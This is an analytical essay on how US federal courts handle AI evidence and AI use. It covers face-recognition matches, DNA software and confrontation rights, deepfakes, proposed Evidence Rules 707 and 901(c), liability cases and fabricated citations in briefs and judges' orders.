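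Later tests were only partly reassuring. According to an update to GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), a research centre found in December 2017 that the system met the required detection rate for every list size from 2 to 50. If the requirement was still 85% and the person sought was in the database, each person on a list of two would have, on average, about a 42% chance of being that person. The centre did not specifically assess false matches. More recent programs are far better. ID Tech Wire reported that, in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one company's program had a miss rate of 0.11% at a false positive rate of one search in a thousand. A judge should expect to see the miss rate and the false positive rate together, and should ask whether the test photographs were as poor as the one from the bank.

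Corroboration, which the guide recommends throughout, can also mislead in facial recognition cases. A face search selects people who look like the robber. If police then show the top candidate to an eyewitness who picks him out, the witness may only be confirming the resemblance that put him on the list. Evidence unrelated to his appearance, such as a fingerprint or the stolen money, is much stronger corroboration.

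### Who the witness is

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this right to "testimonial" statements made out of court, roughly those that a reasonable person would expect prosecutors to use later. The case concerned a woman's recorded statement to police, although the guide first describes it as a ruling about business records. The Court extended the principle to laboratory certificates in 2009.

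Nobody can cross-examine an algorithm, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a defendant might question the software's designer, the person who selected the data or whoever wrote the learning algorithm. For the face match, the specialist who chose which photographs to pass on is a more obvious person to question. Goodwin explained that when FBI agents request a search, a specialist reviews photographs from outside databases by hand and passes on no more than two. The defence can ask about that judgment.

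*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) makes it harder for prosecutors to rely on an analyst's work without calling that analyst to testify. An analyst had tested suspected drugs and then left the laboratory, so a different analyst testified from her notes. The Supreme Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, they are offered for their truth. The defendant may then have a right to confront the absent analyst, although the Court left it to the state courts to decide whether her notes were testimonial. By the same reasoning, an FBI supervisor should not be able to testify in place of the specialist who chose the defendant's photograph from a machine-generated list. *Smith* does not settle how courts should treat the raw list itself, and several federal appeals courts do not consider purely machine-generated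 data to be a person's statement.

The leading case on software is *People v. Wakefield*, a New York murder prosecution. Investigators had found mixtures of several people's DNA, and a program called TrueAllele calculated how much more probable the DNA results were if John Wakefield had contributed to the mixtures than if a stranger had. His lawyers wanted the program's source code, but an intermediate court refused the request in a 2019 ruling listed in the guide's appendix. The court accepted that the program's report was testimonial but held that the source code was not a witness, noting that TrueAllele's creator had testified at length.

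The guide omits the decision of New York's highest court, issued ten months before the guide was published. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) upheld the admission of the DNA evidence. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2022), the court held that the defence had no right to the code, either to challenge the method before trial or to confront the witnesses. Wakefield's lawyer, Matthew Hug (2022), asked the US Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether the Confrontation Clause requires disclosure of the code, but the Court did not take the case.

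The same New York court has been stricter about human analysts. Accurso, in *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction*, describes how the court threw out a robbery conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the testifying analyst took enough part in the final step of producing the DNA profile. With TrueAllele, the software performs much of that interpretation, and the defence gets to question its creator. Questioning the creator is a reasonable substitute for questioning an analyst only if the questioner knows enough about the program to ask where it might fail.

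### Trade secrets and access to code

Companies usually refuse to disclose their code because competitors could copy it. Baker and colleagues suggest that courts could seal the records or borrow procedures used for classified information, which judges and security-cleared lawyers sometimes review in private. They ask whether review by the judge alone could ever replace open argument, but don't answer. Such review would be a poor substitute when the evidence is source code, because few judges could find a fault in thousands of lines without an expert to look for one.

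A better compromise is a protective order, under which the defence's expert examines the code but may not reveal it. A concurring opinion in *Wakefield* recommended this for future cases, and a New Jersey appeals court had already ordered it for TrueAllele in *State v. Pickett* (2021). In 2016, a federal judge in Manhattan let a defence expert examine the DNA program that New York City's laboratory had built, and the expert found that it dropped some data from its calculations in a way the laboratory had not disclosed.

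Section 1835 of the federal criminal code, which the guide offers as authority for protecting secrets, will not help in most of these cases, because the quoted words cover only proceedings "under this chapter", which deals with the theft of trade secrets. The guide describes the section as covering proceedings under the whole code, and calls it the "1996 Defend Trade Secrets Act", though the 1996 law was the Economic Espionage Act. In the robbery trial, the judge would rely on the ordinary power to set conditions on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Legislatures can also settle the matter, as in an Idaho law cited in the guide that opens pretrial risk-scoring tools to public inspection and bars their makers from claiming trade secrecy against a defendant.

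Courts have begun to apply these arguments to face recognition. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the system that had led police to him, including its error rates. The prosecutors did not plan to present the match at trial, but the defence needed the information to challenge the investigation and the eyewitnesses.

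### Does precedent help?

Baker and colleagues argue that AI applications differ in purpose, algorithm and data, so courts must examine each one separately and cannot rely on precedent as they now do for DNA analysis. The comparison undermines their argument because much DNA analysis now depends on the kind of software they have in mind.

Courts have accepted specific programs of this kind. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a trial judge had excluded results from STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele, that linked the defendant to a pistol several people had handled. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed. Its ruling that the program's method can be reliable binds trial judges in that circuit. The guide's list of cases omits *Gissantaner*.

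The guide is still partly right. A ruling on STRmix does not validate TrueAllele, let alone a face-search program, and Rule 702 always requires a judge to check how the expert applied the method. A program validated on mixtures from three people may be unreliable for a mixture from five. Courts can also repeatedly accept a method before there is enough evidence that it is reliable. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that there was too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliably DNA mixtures were interpreted. A court can rely on precedent for the general method, but the judge should still ask whether the version, sample and conditions resemble those that earlier courts approved.

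### Deepfakes

The guide has a short chapter on deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images that AI has made or altered. The chapter correctly predicts disputes over authenticity and mentions digital IDs and cryptographic hashes as remedies. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A hash can show that nobody has altered a video since the hash was made, but a video that was fake from the start will pass the same check.

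Rule 901, which the guide's chapter on evidence does not discuss, sets the general standard for authentication. It requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises a voice or a face is often sufficient, so a good deepfake could meet this standard.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeating expressions, concluded that AI had generated the video, and dismissed the case as a sanction. The fake was poorly made, but judges cannot count on spotting future ones by eye.

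The opposite danger is that people will dismiss real recordings as fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a 2019 lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the company's cars, arguing that famous people are targets for deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the statements.

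### Doctors who use AI

On liability, Baker and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI diagnoses a disease better than most doctors, though even its developer cannot explain how. In one case the AI misses a fatal illness, and in the other it reports cancer on a breast scan, but surgery suggests the patient never had it.

Lowering the score at which the system reports cancer would reduce missed tumours but increase false alarms, so an error alone is poor evidence of negligence. A court should ask whether the hospital chose a reasonable cut-off, knew how well the tool worked on patients like its own, and had someone check the results. The guide notes that a patient might also sue a doctor for ignoring a good AI tool.

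"An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges" wrongly suggests that the healthcare provider would have to show that the medical community accepts the use of the AI. In an ordinary malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. Evidence that other doctors use the tool helps the defence, but the defence does not start with the burden of proof.

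The guide also raises the questions of whether informed consent deals with liability and how much patients need to know about the error rate. Consent would rarely excuse carelessness, because a patient who accepts that a test can fail has not agreed to negligent use of it. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would tell the patient, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Doctors are more likely to have to mention the AI under the second standard, especially if its advice is the main reason for surgery.

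### Cars and chatbots

The guide lists possible defendants in a crash involving a self-driving car, including the owner, the driver or passenger, the manufacturer, the suppliers of parts, and the companies that wrote and installed the software. Its one real example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The guide reports that prosecutors did not charge Uber, but it does not mention that they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

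*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows how a jury can divide the blame for a crash between a driver and a carmaker. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

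Baker and colleagues expected the question of what went wrong inside the "black box" to complicate such cases. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and oversold what it could do. They did not need to explain how a neural network works to make that argument. Crash data was important evidence. Tesla had said it could not find the data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car.

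The guide's examples of physical injury all involve medicine or vehicles, and it does not cover claims that a chatbot's conversation caused a death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed product-liability claims based on the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

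Two cases in the guide's appendix involve Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. That defence is poorly suited to chatbots, because the company's own system writes the replies. The ruling in *Garcia* was preliminary and came from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

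## The guide's place in preparing federal courts for AI

### A common law built from questions

Baker and colleagues wrote in their 2021 brief that it "is for judges to develop a common law of AI". Common law develops through decisions in individual cases, without a legislature or committee writing rules in advance. The guide takes the same case-by-case approach. Baker and colleagues want judges and lawyers to know enough to ask "the right questions, at the right moment, in the right depth", and the guide does not list systems that courts should admit or exclude.

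When a judge asks how a face-search program performed on photographs as poor as the one in the case, the party offering the match has to find out. The judge then rules and gives reasons, which an appeals court can review. Other judges can then ask the same question without having to think of it themselves. The guide puts so much weight on the record because later judges have nothing to follow if the first judge gives no reasons.

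The plan for a common law fits awkwardly with the guide's warning that changing technology will make precedent less useful. It makes more sense as a way to accumulate questions, because a good question about test data will still apply to the next version of a program, even if a ruling on the current version does not.

It also has gaps that better-informed judges cannot close. Many cases end before anyone rules, as *Garcia* did when the parties settled. Appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on evidence, so two judges could treat the same program differently and both be upheld. And a judge can question an AI system only if someone mentions that the police or the other side used one.

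### The Reference Manual chapter

Baker and Hobart (2025) have since written the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* for a more prominent publication, the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). Mittelsteadt is not an author of the new guide. The Federal Judicial Center produced the manual jointly with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and published it on 31 December 2025. Judges consult and cite the manual on subjects from DNA to toxicology.

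The chapter is new to the manual, as the litigator Dellefave (2026) notes. The previous edition dated from 2011. The chapter is about 80 pages long, according to the table of contents published by Bexis, a blogger on drug and device law. It follows a chapter on computer science by other authors. That should help, because the guide was weakest where two lawyers and a policy researcher had to explain computing by themselves.

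Syracuse University College of Law (2023) was already listing the chapter in autumn 2023 as forthcoming that year, so work on it overlapped with work on the guide, and it was not a reward for the guide's success. Because publication was delayed, judges did not have the chapter when chatbots first reached the courts.

### Proposed Rule 707

While Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt were educating judges about AI, federal rule-makers were considering whether education was enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, spent three years studying AI. Its May 2026 report described a gap in Rule 702, which does not clearly cover AI output offered without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's example is a face match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how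 the system works.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed.

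Supporters saw a loophole in the standard for expert testimony. The American College of Trial Lawyers argued that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some other commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait.

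Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout would literally qualify. It also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the proposed rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule explaining how to admit AI output without an expert might suggest that doing so is normal.

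Another objection was that standards written for people fit machines badly. A witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules hearing in January 2026 said that judges should not have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to algorithms. But under separate standards, the same output could pass or fail depending on whether an expert presented it.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version:

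- covers "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a 2020 statute;
- ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence;
- allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances;
- requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice.

The explanatory note to draft Rule 707 lists questions a judge should consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether outsiders have evaluated it. The guide raises most of the same questions, but under its approach a judge or an opponent has to think to ask them, whereas Rule 707 would require the party offering the evidence to prove the answers.

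In the imagined bank robbery, the prosecutor would have to tell the defence about the face match in advance and would normally need an expert. That expert would have to explain why an 86% detection rate, measured on people known to be in the database, is informative about a robber who may not be in it. This would be better than relying on the defence lawyer to notice the difference.

Oddly, once the expert has satisfied the judge, the new draft still lets the party present the output to the jury without the expert. The note concedes that the inability to cross-examine a machine is a concern. It suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes, but a general warning is a weak replacement for a witness who can be asked about a particular mistake.

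The narrower definition may also exclude too much, because it covers only systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. DNA software such as TrueAllele calculates how well the evidence fits one explanation compared with another, and lawyers could argue over whether that is a prediction. The note also repeats one of the guide's misconceptions when it says that some systems are inexplicable because "the machine has developed the ability to program itself". Training adjusts a model's weights, and large models are hard to explain because they have so many weights.

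Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who thinks the existing rules mostly work. He agrees there is a gap when non-experts testify. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. As his article's title indicates, Bellin looks to the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as true. The committee considered that rule a poor fit because courts deal with hearsay by letting lawyers cross-examine the speaker. Another obstacle is that the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts.

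However well drafted, Rule 707 would not apply to much of what the guide covers, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply at sentencing, in bail hearings or when a judge issues a warrant. The rule would therefore not cover risk scores like those in *Loomis*, or a face match that police used only to find a suspect. In such cases, federal judges would still have to rely on the Constitution, any relevant statutes and their own questions.

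### The deepfake draft

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. The current test requires only that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. The draft would add two steps. A party who calls an item an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the other side would have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

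The second step would take some decisions away from juries. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is real, but accepts that a reasonable juror could believe it is. The judge would admit the recording under the current rule but exclude it under the draft. The committee justifies this by pointing out that anyone can now make a convincing fake cheaply, and that a witness who sincerely recognises a voice may be wrong.

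The first step is meant to stop lawyers from calling every inconvenient video a deepfake. Tesla's argument in *Huang* that famous people are frequent targets would fail here, because Tesla offered no evidence about the recordings themselves. But the better the fake, the harder this step becomes for an honest challenger. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, lists eight kinds of evidence that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested a challenger could use, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa counts at most two that concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. A defendant who has only a copy of the file may struggle to find the others, though Capra's list includes the absence of the original.

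The main argument for waiting is that such disputes are rare. In January 2026, the FJC surveyed every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, along with judges of two specialised courts, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 of them, fewer than 2%, said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

The survey counted only challenges, however, so a fake that nobody questioned would not appear in it. One judge responding to the survey reported a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, leading to an indictment that the government later dropped. The public did not learn of the fabrication until the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established that AI produced the material. The case shows that a fake can lead to an indictment, but it is a poor argument for Rule 901(c),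 because the evidence rules do not apply to grand juries and the draft rule would not have stopped the indictment.

### The rules after the October 2026 meeting

In May 2026, the committee put off both drafts until technology experts could discuss them that autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of Rule 707 was by then more than three years from taking effect.

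The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She said there is no universal check because each company has its own system of watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI output. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said people could not distinguish recent models' output from authentic material. Brinsa points out that both had worked on systems for labelling AI content. They know the subject well, but their employers also benefit if courts depend on such labels.

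The warnings did not produce a rule. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, federal courts handle AI case by case, as Baker and colleagues envisaged, partly because rule-makers have not agreed on an alternative.

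The committee can more easily defend delaying a rule on deepfakes than one on AI output. A deepfake rule could create extra litigation for parties with genuine recordings, and the committee already has a working draft to build on if deepfake cases become more common. Rule 702 already has a gap for AI output, however, and the committee's own example involves a technology that police have used for years. Judges can partly fill that gap by requiring an expert whenever a machine's conclusion would need one if it came from a person.

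### Invented citations

Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt expected AI to reach judges as evidence or as a risk score. It soon also appeared in lawyers' briefs. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), decided four months after the guide came out, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Such errors occur because a language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before. Legal citations have a very regular form (two names, a volume, a page and a year), so a model can compose a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. The guide's advice that AI "predicts; it does not conclude" applies well to this problem, although Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt had search engines and face matching in mind.

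Courts could already punish lawyers for citing fake cases, because federal rules make lawyers responsible for the legal arguments they sign. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea in 2024. Many judges have issued their own orders. By July 2026, Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) was describing judges as "AI firewalls" who set guidelines for their courtrooms and reprimand people for citing fake cases. Penalties have not ended the problem, perhaps because lawyers who skip the check expect the citations to be real.

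### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges' chambers then made similar mistakes. In the summer of 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out serious errors. These included nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotations, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

Both judges explained themselves that October in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals said that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT on an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit. Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*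 (2025) reported that Neals banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting.

A judge's error can do more damage than a lawyer's. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told the ABA Journal that lawyers who make mistakes get sanctioned, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." The common law that courts develop about AI could therefore include law that AI fabricated. Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit cited Neals's opinion as support before he withdrew it.

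By then, the federal courts' administrators had begun to respond. Robert Conrad, who directed the Administrative Office of the US Courts, told Grassley that a task force set up in early 2025 had produced interim guidance, which his office sent to courts on 31 July. The guidance permits judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. It also tells them to verify whatever AI produces and to consider whether to disclose its use. It encourages each court to set its own policy.

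Much about AI use in federal courts depends on local choice. In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said that federal judges were "all operating on an ad hoc basis", with 94 districts and about as many separate IT departments. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists misuse of AI tools among the hottest topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders in September 2026.

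### How many judges use AI, and what they are told

Rodriguez also helped measure how widely federal judges use AI. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. More than 60% of respondents reported using AI, according to *AI tools are widely used by federal judges, study finds*. Random sampling avoids the worst faults of a volunteer poll, but judges still chose whether to reply, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The figure also counts judges who occasionally try a research tool together with those who draft with a chatbot every day.

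These judges need different advice from what the guide offers. In 2025, Rodriguez, Schlegel, three other judges and a computer science professor offered some of it in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a short set of guidelines. The text reproduced in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* is intended as "general, non-technical advice" and focuses on generative AI. It has little on how a neural network works or how to admit a facial recognition match as evidence. The guidelines suggest that AI might help with tasks such as summarising briefs, building timelines and editing drafts. They warn judges to protect confidential information and to remember that they alone are responsible for their rulings.

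The guidelines also warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine produced it, and about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour an answer that supports what one already thinks. The warning about confirmation bias usefully corrects the guide's advice on corroborating risk scores.

Both texts depend on people checking the machine's work, and some of that work is much easier to check. A clerk can look up a citation in a minute and discover that the case does not exist. But if a chatbot summarises a 300-page record and leaves out the one document that helps the defendant, the summary contains nothing false to look up. To find the omission, the clerk would have to read the full record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.
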